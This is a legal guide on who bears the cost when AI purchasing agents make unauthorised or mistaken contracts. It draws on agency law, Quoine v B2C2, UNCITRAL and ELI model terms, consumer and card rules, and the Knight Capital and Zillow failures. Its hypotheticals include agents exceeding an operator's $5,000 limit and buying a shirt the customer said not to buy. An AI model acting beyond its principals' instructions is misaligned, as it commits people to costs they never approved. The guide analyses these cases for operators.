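Suppose the café chain tells its agent never to place an order above $5,000. The agent emails an equipment dealer and accepts a quotation of $20,000 for two espresso machines. The likely results under US law are these:

| What the dealer knew | If agency rules apply by analogy | If the agent is only a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the limit; the chain has paid for similar orders from this account | Binding, through apparent authority | Binding, as the chain's own acceptance |
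| The chain had told the dealer about the $5,000 limit | Not binding, unless the chain later approves the order | Probably not binding, since the dealer could not reasonably think the chain had agreed |
| Nothing about the limit; every earlier order was under $500 | Depends on whether a reasonable dealer would have checked | Probably binding, unless the dealer had reason to suspect a mistake |
| Nothing about the chain except the agent's claim that it could spend $50,000 | Doubtful, though the chain's email address may be enough | Probably binding |

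The approaches agree on the two simplest cases, shown in the first two rows. A limit gives the chain considerable protection if the dealer knew about it when the contract was made, but little if the dealer had never heard of it. If the chain sends its purchasing policy the following morning, the policy arrives too late to count.

A spending cap on the agent's card does not change this, because it limits only what the agent can pay. If the card declined the $20,000 charge, the chain would have to pay some other way or breach the contract. The chain could try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the AI. UNCITRAL leaves such claims to other law, and Desai and Riedl expect suppliers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do.

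The chain can also lose a good defence by its own conduct. If it learns that the order was unauthorised and still installs the machines, a court will probably find that it has ratified the order, meaning approved it afterwards. A manager who wants to dispute an order should therefore object promptly and leave the goods unused.

Telling the dealer about the limit is less certain to work if the dealer also uses an AI agent. If the chain prints the limit at the foot of every email and only the dealer's software reads it, it is unclear whether the dealer "knew" about the limit. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on what a party knows or intends when a system acts for it, but they left the question to judges. Until courts answer it, the chain would do better to have a person at the dealer confirm the limit in writing. Later sections cover limits that a seller's software can check automatically.

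### After the agent is switched off

When a manager switches an agent off, the agent's actual authority ends. But under section 3.11 of the Restatement, its apparent authority continues until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. The rule was written for people, such as a dismissed buyer who keeps visiting suppliers. A court that treats the agent as a tool would probably reach a similar result, because a message from the operator's usual account still appears to come from the operator.

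On Thursday at 9:10 the café manager switched off the purchasing agent. Suppose she missed a sub-agent that had its own access to the email account, and at 9:40 it accepted another quotation from the roaster. If the roaster had been filling orders from that address for months and nobody had told him of any change, the second order would probably bind the chain as well. If he had read an email from the manager at 9:15 telling him to ignore further orders from that address, the second order probably would not bind the chain.

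UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce has a comparable rule on notice. In some situations, the recipient of a message can treat it as the apparent sender's even if an unauthorised person sent it. The recipient loses that protection once the apparent sender has warned that the message is not its own and the recipient has had reasonable time to act. UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by the 1996 law, though some left out its article on attribution.

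The operator should first notify everyone the agent has dealt with and everyone who has sent it a quotation. The notice should include the account name, the time from which orders no longer count, and a contact person. The operator cannot write to sellers it does not know about, so it also has to close the account. If a replacement agent uses the same address, suppliers may not notice the change, so someone has to tell them if the new agent has a lower limit.

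A notice about future orders does not cancel existing ones, and it might not withdraw offers the agent has already sent. If the agent offered on Wednesday to buy a grinder for $3,000, the seller might accept on Thursday afternoon and form a contract hours after the shutdown. The operator can generally withdraw an offer only if the withdrawal reaches the seller before the seller accepts. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, a merchant's signed offer that promises to stay open can be irrevocable for up to three months.

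### Leases and other contracts that need a signature

Most business contracts need no particular form, so an agent can make one by email or phone. But most US states require a signed writing for a sale of goods for $500 or more, a lease longer than a year, or a contract that nobody could perform within a year.

These rules rarely protect an operator whose agent uses email. Under UETA, an electronic record counts as writing and an electronic signature as a signature. The signature can be any symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign, so a typed name may be enough. A court could find the café chain's intent in its decision to let the agent send emails under the chain's name. In the English case *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a judge accepted an email footer as a signature on an agreement about land. The software had added the footer automatically, but someone had set it up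 and the sender knew it would appear.

Laws elsewhere phrase the test differently. Mauritius's new act accepts an electronic signature if a suitably reliable method identifies the party and indicates that party's intention about the contents. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting leaves it to other laws to determine how a system can satisfy a signature requirement.

A deal by phone can become enforceable too. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, if one merchant sends another a written confirmation of an oral sale, the recipient has ten days after receiving it to object in writing. After that, the recipient can no longer use its missing signature as a defense, provided it had reason to know what the confirmation contained. A person should therefore check the agent's inbox, because otherwise the agent that made the mistake may be the only one to read the confirmation before the ten days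 pass.

Long leases are harder for an agent to complete alone. If an agent signs a lease of more than a year for a tenant in California, the lease is invalid unless the tenant has authorized the agent in a signed document. If Luna had signed the three-year lease on Andon Market, the landlord would have been wise to ask the founders for that document. But a court might treat the software as a tool and the signature as the founders' own, in which case the rule would not apply.

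In England, a lease of more than three years requires a deed. An individual signing a deed needs a physically present witness, and a company generally needs either two authorised signatories or a director and a witness, so an AI agent cannot execute a deed alone. But a signed agreement to take the lease can be enforceable before anyone executes the deed, and after *Neocleous* an email might be enough to sign that agreement. An operator who wants to keep its agent out of long leases has to stop it from agreeing terms by email as well as from signing the final document.

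## Check whether a mistaken contract can be cancelled

An operator whose agent has made a bad contract should usually start by asking the other party to cancel it. A coffee roaster who has not yet bought beans for a 400 kg order loses little by agreeing, and he may want to keep the customer. If he refuses, the operator needs a right to cancel. The contract may contain one, such as a returns policy or a break clause. Otherwise the operator has to rely on the law, which gives businesses few rights to cancel because it protects sellers who honestly believed an order was intended. Consumers have more rights, but lawmakers wrote most of them for people who make purchases themselves rather than through an agent.

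### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The leading case on mistakes by trading programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that read prices on other exchanges and placed buy and sell orders so that customers always had someone to trade with.

On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to this program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It sent no warning because its error alerts were off. Over the next six days, the supply of orders on the exchange ran down. Then, on the night of April 19:

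1. The exchange's software valued customers' positions against the few remaining orders, and concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans.
2. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. The cheapest ether left came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was asking about 10 bitcoin for each ether. The going rate was about 0.04.

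B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it found too few orders to calculate one. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software didn't check whether the two customers could pay. One of them had about 13.5 bitcoin, and the exchange's software spent about 3,000 on its behalf.

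At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial and, by four judges to one, on appeal.

### Why Quoine could not simply reverse the trades

Quoine's first obstacle was its own terms, which made an order "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it. The court held that this term bound Quoine as well as its customers. It also refused to read in an unwritten right to reverse abnormal trades, because that right would contradict the written term.

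Quoine also relied on a statement about the risks of virtual currency, which it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades. One sentence in it allowed Quoine to cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". The judges found that this sentence had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had not told customers that it was changing the terms and the statement looked like a summary of risks. Even if the sentence had been part of the contract, it would have covered only values that the system had miscalculated. B2C2's software had offered to sell at the price Boonen set, and Quoine's software had bought at the best available price, as designed.

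Quoine broke its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades. It had no right to do so, even though the price was absurd and B2C2 quickly saw that something had gone wrong. The trial judge declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that this would have caused substantial hardship. Quoine was still liable for damages, and the court left the amount for a later hearing.

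An operator can make the same error by turning away deliveries or taking back a refund before checking its rights. If the café chain refuses the roaster's coffee and a court later finds the order binding, the chain will have broken the contract. It should object to the order but get legal advice before reversing anything. Quoine could also have avoided the dispute by including a clear cancellation rule in its terms, as some exchanges do.

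### Mistakes about the terms and mistakes about the facts

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, meaning a mistake by only one party. Singapore law has two versions of this defence. If the other party knew about a mistake over a fundamental term, the contract is void, so it never existed. If the other party didn't know about the mistake but should have, and also behaved unconscionably, the contract is voidable, so it stands until the mistaken party gets it set aside. English courts seem to accept only the version that requires actual knowledge.

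A mistake over a fundamental term concerns what the parties agreed, such as the price or quantity. A mistake about the facts behind the decision is usually not enough to cancel a contract. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English case followed by the Singapore Court of Appeal, a company settled a claim over a ship's delay after getting the unloading date wrong by 11 days. The other side noticed and kept quiet. The settlement was still binding because the unloading date was not one of its terms.

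This distinction will often count against operators, because many of their agents' mistakes are about facts. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The café and its supplier agreed on the eggs, the number and the price. Under the English rule, the café would have to pay even if the supplier knew about the missing stove. Employees talked Anthropic's shop agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, but they also agreed a clear price with it. The shop would have a better case if an employee had lied to the agent, because someone led into a contract by a false statement usually has a right to cancel it.

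The Singapore judges put the mistake in *Quoine* in the same category. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but this was not a mistake about the terms of the trades.

### Whose knowledge counted, and when

The court nevertheless considered whether B2C2 knew about the mistake. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A programmer had therefore fixed in advance how B2C2's software would respond to an empty market, and the court looked at what that programmer knew.

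The court asked whether Boonen had set his price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake. It considered what he knew from the time he programmed the software until the trades took place. If Boonen had learned of Quoine's fault on April 18 and left his software running to exploit it, his knowledge would have counted. His email on the morning after the trades fell outside that period.

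The evidence favoured B2C2. Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price unlikely and had not considered forced purchases for borrowers.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, agreed that Quoine's terms gave it no right to cancel, but he would have released it from the trades under the law of mistake. He thought it unrealistic to look for knowledge of a mistake in a programmer who had written the code months earlier. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened, and he thought such a trader would obviously conclude that a system had broken down. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as it saw the trades, and nobody had suggested that cancelling them would harm anyone else.

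The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs without reviewing each deal, and that Mance's approach would give them a chance to review trades afterwards, which they had not bargained for. That argument is strong for fast markets. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. The argument is weaker for a coffee order that nobody will start to fill for weeks, where Mance's test would produce fairer results. Still, an operator in Singapore has to plan around the majority's rule.

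US courts are more willing to release a mistaken party. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party can generally cancel over a serious mistake about a basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a car dealer to advertise a Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. California's Supreme Court let the dealer cancel the contract, even though the buyer had not known about the error. The café chain could argue that a tenfold increase gave the roaster reason to know of the mistake.

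But a US court can refuse relief if it is reasonable for the mistaken party to bear the risk. The roaster would argue that a business accepts that risk when it lets an agent buy without supervision. Most operators know that their agents make mistakes, whereas the dealer had no particular reason to expect the newspaper's one-off error.

### When no programmer fixed the output

The test in *Quoine* is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. The same request can produce different replies, and nobody decides in advance how the agent will answer a particular supplier. The engineers who trained the model probably knew nothing about the roaster, and the operator wrote the agent's instructions but not its emails. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of [their] own".

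Suppose the roaster also uses an AI agent, which accepts an order for 400 kg from a chain that has always bought 40. Nobody at the roastery saw the order, and nobody set up the agent to exploit customers' mistakes. On a strict reading of *Quoine*, the chain would lose, however obvious the error would have been to a person. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academics whom the court quoted, had warned that firms could escape the law of mistake entirely by letting software make their contracts.

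A court could avoid that result by focusing on the people who run the agent, whom the majority had already included along with programmers. If the roaster had seen his agent accept several orders with an extra zero and done nothing, a court could treat him as knowing about the next one. If the agent's log included "this quantity looks like a typo" before the order was accepted, the chain would argue that the roastery knew, although no settled rule treats a program's notes as its user's knowledge.

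The randomness of language models could also help the chain. In *Quoine*, the judges relied on both programs having worked as intended. They thought the parties had accepted whatever the programs did, at least within their programmed parameters. An agent that reads "40 kg" and orders 400 has not worked as intended, and the mistake concerns the quantity, which is a term of the contract. This would strengthen the chain's case on one part of the test, but the chain would still have to show that the roaster knew of the mistake.

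### Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL wrote Article 8 of its Model Law on Automated Contracting mainly for systems whose output is hard to predict. The article is optional, because the drafters thought existing law could deal with unexpected actions and that a special rule might interfere with national contract law. They included it for countries that want one. Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an automated system's action if two conditions hold:

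- The party responsible for the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Article 8 is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, since it doesn't refer to the programmer or require anyone to have behaved badly. Suppose the café manager correctly tells the agent to buy 40 kg, and it orders 400. If the roaster has delivered 40 kg a month for years, the chain can probably meet both conditions. A new supplier might think 400 kg was a normal order for a chain of cafés, and could then hold the chain to it.

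The chain's case is weaker if the manager typed the extra zero herself, because a business should expect an agent to follow its instructions. She could argue that her slip was a programming error, which Article 8 can cover, according to UNCITRAL's guide.

Operators may also find it harder to meet the first condition as they learn more about their agents' faults. Under the guide, a court can consider what the operator had been told about how the system works. If the supplier's documentation warns that the agent sometimes misreads quantities, the roaster can argue that the chain should have expected a wrong quantity eventually. The guide says this information may not be decisive if the operator could not easily understand it.

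The parties can agree to exclude Article 8. No jurisdiction is known to have enacted the Model Law yet, so the article is mainly useful as a template for clauses in businesses' own contracts.

### Four draft terms for business contracts

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that proposes legal reforms, is preparing such wording with UNCITRAL. The latest version, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), is a working draft dated May 28, 2026. The institute has not adopted it, but businesses can already borrow from it.

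The draft generally makes each party responsible for what its own system does, then offers four ways to deal with an "unexpected outcome". The parties can define that phrase by the limits in their contract, by what they could reasonably expect, or by the settings the user gave the system.

Suppose the chain and the roaster have signed a framework contract under which the chain's agent may order up to 60 kg a month. On Monday the agent, told to buy 40 kg, orders 400. The manager notices on Thursday. The order is an unexpected outcome under any of the three definitions, but the result depends on the option in the contract:

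| Option | What the draft provides | Result for the 400 kg order |
|---|---|---|
| A | An unexpected outcome does not bind the user | The chain owes nothing, even if it never tells the roaster |
| B | The user may object promptly to an action it could not reasonably have expected, and both parties review it | The chain objects on Thursday, but gets out only if the roaster agrees |
| C | An unexpected outcome does not bind the user, who must promptly reject it or may promptly accept it | The chain can reject the coffee or choose to keep it |
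| D | An unexpected outcome does not bind the user who rejects it promptly, but silence or delay makes it binding | Notice on Thursday probably frees the chain; waiting for the first delivery probably does not |

Option A is hard on the roaster, who might buy beans for an order that doesn't exist. Option B gives the chain little more than it could get by asking. Option C lets the chain keep the order if coffee prices rise between Monday and Thursday and reject it if they fall. The draft also has no rule for what happens if the chain sends neither notice. Option D gives both sides the most certainty, and most operators could reasonably ask for it.

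The draft does not define "prompt", so the parties should agree on a limit in days that is longer than the operator usually takes to notice a faulty commitment. A two-day limit would have expired before the café manager read the delivery schedule on Thursday.

The choice of definition matters when the fault lies in the instructions. If the manager typed 400 by mistake, the agent followed its settings, so a definition based on the user's settings may not cover the order. A definition based on the contract's 60 kg limit would cover it. But the draft also requires each party to keep its system's settings within the contract, and the chain might owe the roaster damages for getting them wrong.

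The parties can also list the systems they may use. In one version of the draft, a party that uses an unlisted system is responsible for everything that system does and cannot reject unexpected outcomes. An operator that replaces a faulty agent should therefore check whether the contract covers the new one.

### Withdrawal rights and typing errors

Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The 14 days start when the goods arrive or, for services, when the customer makes the contract. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the customer usually pays to send the goods back. Since June 2026, EU rules have required online sellers to provide a withdrawal button. The UK has a similar 14-day right. The United States has no general right to cancel an online purchase, though many shops accept returns.

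The EU right has exceptions for goods made to order, food that spoils quickly, sealed hygiene products that the customer has opened, and hotel rooms or events on fixed dates. It also doesn't cover most transport tickets. These exceptions include much of what people are likely to ask an agent to buy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the examples of an agent booking the wrong hotel or a flight at a bad time. An EU customer could return the wrong bag within 14 days, but would have to rely on the hotel's or airline's own terms to cancel a booking.

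Businesses do not have this right. The café chain cannot use it to cancel a coffee order, nor can a self-employed designer whose agent buys the wrong printer for her studio.

Some laws also protect a person who makes a typing error on a seller's automated system. In the United States, UETA lets an individual cancel if the system gave no chance to correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from the goods. The UN's Electronic Communications Convention has a similar rule for people buying for a business. According to UNCITRAL, Singapore and Russia have joined the convention, while China and South Korea have only signed it.

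The typing-error rules protect people, so they do not clearly cover an AI agent that enters the wrong number in a seller's form. They don't cover the café manager's error either, because she made it in her instructions to her own agent, not on the roaster's system. Most online shops also show a confirmation page before taking an order, which removes the right to cancel because it gives the buyer a chance to correct the error. An agent may click through that page without the customer seeing it.

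### Card disputes and instant payments

A buyer who cannot cancel the contract may still be able to get the payment back. Luitel (2026) describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. None of these records connects the charge to the task the customer gave.

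US law limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card. On a debit card, the limit is $50 if the consumer reports the problem within two business days and $500 after that, but a consumer who ignores a bank statement for 60 days can lose more. These limits would cover the shirt only if its purchase counted as unauthorised.

The debit card rules may well not treat an AI agent's mistaken payment as unauthorised. Under those rules, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. But a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is liable for everything that person spends, even beyond the agreed limit, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a consumer who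 gives card details to an AI agent.

Others consider the question open because the rules do not specify whether software can count as a person with authority to pay. But the customer may lose either way, having given the card to something like a co-worker or made the payment using a tool. The customer would have a much better claim if a thief had taken over the agent.

Credit card rules give consumers slightly more protection. The rules include apparent authority, which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But they also let consumers dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, so the customer could try refusing the shirt when it arrives. This does not help a customer who has accepted a correct delivery and now regrets the purchase.

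If courts treated agents' mistakes as unauthorised payments, banks would bear much of the cost. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm that advises banks, describes a restaurant's AI system ordering 260 chicken nuggets by accident. Kitchen staff can catch an error like that, but a second AI agent that fills the order and charges the customer might not.

Card companies have started to set their own rules. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells card dispute services, says that Visa's rules of October 24 make cardholders responsible for the actions of an agent payment provider and create no separate procedure for disputing its purchases. The Paypers reports that American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network. A customer's chance of a refund may therefore depend on which card the agent uses.

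Having the customer approve each payment avoids some of these disputes. According to Chargeflow, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 for some US subscribers, who confirm every purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. The check gives the customer a chance to stop the shirt order, but a customer who approves it will find it very hard to claim later that the payment was unauthorised.

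Most of these legal limits protect consumers, so a business has to rely mainly on its card agreement and the card network's rules. Those rules often allow disputes for up to 120 days, but an agent's bad judgment is not normally valid grounds for one. Even a successful dispute leaves the contract in place. If the café chain gets its first $4,800 back from the card company, the roaster can still sue for the money and keep delivering under the contract.

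Instant bank transfers are harder to recover than card payments. On the US instant payment networks, a transfer is final within seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse. British banks must reimburse many victims of payment scams up to £85,000, but not customers who knowingly paid a real seller and regret the purchase. An operator that expects its agent to make mistakes should therefore give it a card rather than access to instant transfers.

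### The law at the end of 2026

Chargeflow reported in November 2026 that no law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK deals specifically with purchases by AI agents. The British Treasury has asked whether payment rules on consent and liability need to change for agents. Its consultation closed on October 6, and it had published no response by mid-November. In September, US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson argued against new laws for AI agents at this stage.

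On November 11, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask them before every purchase, some purchases or none. Consumers would keep their usual rights when an agent buys for them. But the proposal leaves the validity of the contract to national law, so it would prevent some bad purchases without creating a new right to cancel them. It still has to pass the European Parliament and the Council, and would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

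An operator or consumer with a mistaken contract today therefore has these options:

| Route | Who can use it | Deadline | What it leaves unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the other party to cancel | Anyone | None, but best before the seller has spent money on the order | Any fee the seller asks for |
| Unilateral mistake | A party whose counterpart knew of the mistake; US law is more generous | Object as soon as the mistake comes to light | The value of anything used, plus legal costs |
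| Article 8 of the Model Law | A party to a contract in a country that has enacted it | None stated | Claims under other laws |
| European Law Institute's option D | Businesses that put it in their contract beforehand | Prompt notice | Possible damages if the operator set up the agent wrongly |
| EU right of withdrawal | Consumers, with exceptions | 14 days from delivery of goods, or from the contract for services | Usually return postage, and any loss of value from using the goods |
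| Typing-error rules | A person using a seller's system that gave no chance to correct the error | Promptly after discovering the error | Usually nothing, if the buyer has not benefited from the goods |
| Card dispute | Cardholders with a ground that the rules recognise | Often 60 days from the statement under US law, or up to 120 days under card network rules | The seller's claim for the price, if the contract is valid |
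| Request to return an instant payment | The sender, through its bank | Immediately, before the recipient moves the money | The whole payment, if the recipient refuses |

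## Measure what is still owed after the agent stops

If the other party won't cancel a mistaken contract and the law doesn't help, the operator has to perform the contract or pay to leave it. Either can cost far more than the agent had spent before the operator stopped it. Two companies had this problem with automated systems much simpler than today's agents. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital stopped a faulty program within an hour but still lost over $460 million. The property website Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy homes in October 2021 but was still completing purchases the following January.

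### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, took customers' orders and split them into smaller orders for the exchanges. Knight updated the router in July 2012 so that it could join a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was to start on August 1. The fault had been building up for years, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US securities regulator's findings on the case:

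1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's. Nobody retested it.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed the new code, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

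When the market opened on August 1, orders carrying that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them.

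From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had read them would have had up to an hour and a half to fix the server before the market opened at 9:30.

A spending limit did not help either, because no automatic control connected it to the router. The unwanted trades went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a limit of $2 million, and Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account soon after the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell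 which program was responsible.

While looking for the fault, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The episode shows that an attempted correction can add commitments if the system keeps running.

### Why most of the trades stood

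US exchanges can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous". At Nasdaq, this means a price "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", according to Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012). Quoine's own terms gave it no such power. But the rule covers only wrong prices, so it doesn't help a firm that buys a thousand times too many shares at the market price.

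The exchanges had recently made the rule stricter. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, some shares briefly traded for as little as a cent. The exchanges announced that they would cancel trades at least 60% away from the last price before the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Clearly erroneous' trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010). Traders learned the 60% figure only at the end of the day. In September 2010 the exchanges adopted fixed percentages and gave up much of their discretion to depart from them, including when an error affects five or more stocks within five minutes, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010).

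On the day of Knight's error, the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. Even in those six, it cancelled only trades priced at least 30% above or below the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). A few prices moved much further than that, such as Wizzard Software's, which rose from $3.50 at the previous night's close to above $14. But the SEC found only 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Under the 30% threshold, the exchange let trades stand at prices 10% or 20% too high, even though they were expensive for Knight.

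SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that clear rules on which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty, according to the law firm CMS (2012). People who had sold shares to Knight could safely spend the money. The rules can still rescue a firm if its trades are far enough from the market price. A year later, a Goldman Sachs program made a very large number of options trades at prices well away from the market, and the exchanges were going to cancel them, according to the brokerage Themis Trading (2013).

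### What it cost Knight to get out

Knight sold all the shares it had bought by mistake, and on August 2 it put its loss at $440 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, explains that Knight's own buying had pushed prices up, so it had to sell for less than it had paid. The loss exceeded the firm's revenue of $289 million for the previous quarter.

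The final loss was $461.1 million, according to Wagner (2012) in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, or about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. An operator who estimated the loss from the size of the positions alone would have put it 14 times too high, while the $2 million limit would have suggested almost no loss.

Knight also recorded a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position, and paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under a 2010 market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). Its parent company combined with a rival, GETCO, the following July. All of this was separate from the cost of closing the positions, so an operator that counts only what it owes under its contracts will underestimate the damage a large failure can do.

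### Zillow stopped signing and kept buying

Zillow Offers bought homes for cash, made light repairs and resold them. To make money, it had to predict prices three to six months ahead. From July to September 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow could be sure it had paid too much for a home only when it tried to resell it. Its detection lag, the time between the first faulty commitment and noticing the fault, was therefore probably months, compared with less than an hour at Knight.

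On October 18, 2021, Zillow announced that it would sign no more contracts to buy homes that year because it could not renovate them fast enough. On November 2 it decided to close its home-buying business, which its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed on the unpredictability of home prices. Zillow then owned about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200, according to *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021).

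By then, Zillow (2021) had written down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the last quarter of the year, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. On its earnings call (2021), Zillow said these homes were already under contract. The company expected its stock of homes to keep growing until the end of the year, more than two months after it had stopped signing purchase contracts.

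Zillow could have cancelled most of those contracts. According to Zillow's *Form 10-Q*, its quarterly report to investors, the homes under contract at the end of September were worth $3.3 billion, and the company could cancel the purchases "without significant penalty". It had $7.7 million in nonrefundable deposits. On these figures, cancelling would have cost a small fraction of the loss Zillow expected from completing the purchases.

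Zillow went ahead with the purchases, perhaps for good reasons. A Zillow survey found that nearly two-thirds of people selling a home are buying another at the same time, so cancelling might have left thousands of households unable to pay for their next home. Zillow's main business also depends on the goodwill of homeowners and estate agents. An operator may decide not to cancel a contract even when cancelling is cheap, and its estimate of shutdown costs should allow for that.

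The purchases turned out better than Zillow had feared. The outcomes below come mostly from its annual report, Zillow's *Form 10-K*:

| | Forecast on November 2, 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on homes, October to December | $240 million to $265 million | Write-downs of at most about $104 million |
| Other costs of closing | $175 million to $230 million, mainly by mid-2022 | About $82 million by the end of 2021, with more due in 2022 |
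| Selling the homes | Mostly by the end of June 2022 | Over 85% sold or promised to buyers by early February 2022 |

The $104 million is the year's $407.9 million in write-downs minus the $304 million recorded by September. It is not exactly comparable to the forecast, which covered losses of any kind. But even after the write-downs, revenue from homes in the last quarter slightly exceeded their cost, so the forecast seems to have been too pessimistic.

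Zillow's Homes segment, which included Zillow Offers, still lost about $342 million before tax in that quarter, because it also had to cover staff, selling, interest and closure costs. Severance and other payments to departing employees made up $60.8 million of the closure costs. Zillow completed its last purchases by January 31, 2022, 15 weeks after it stopped signing purchase contracts. By the end of September 2022, the discontinued business had no assets left on Zillow's balance sheet, though it had lost a further $13 million that year.

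### How much of Zillow's pricing was automatic

The algorithm was only partly responsible for the failure of Zillow Offers. In February 2021, Zillow began using its automated estimate of a home's value as an initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities (Zillow, 2021). An inspector still visited the home after the owner accepted and before Zillow paid (Claims Journal, 2021).

Investors who are suing Zillow describe a larger human role. Their complaint, which a judge summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), concerns "Project Ketchup", a plan to help Zillow catch up with its competitors. Zillow had set its offers with an algorithm and specialist pricing analysts. Under the plan, the investors say, purchasing managers raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on the homes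 it sold in the last quarter of 2021, so increases of that size could explain much of the loss if managers made them often.

No court has yet tested these allegations. The trial is set for September 2027 (Law360, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*), and Real Estate News (2026) reports that Zillow has asked the US Supreme Court to reverse a ruling that lets the investors sue as a group. But management made at least part of the mistake. Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, told analysts in 2021 that the company had decided to buy faster, and its pricing model was failing to keep up at the time (The Real Deal, *Hubris vs. machines vs. humans*, 2021).

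### How far these losses apply to AI agents

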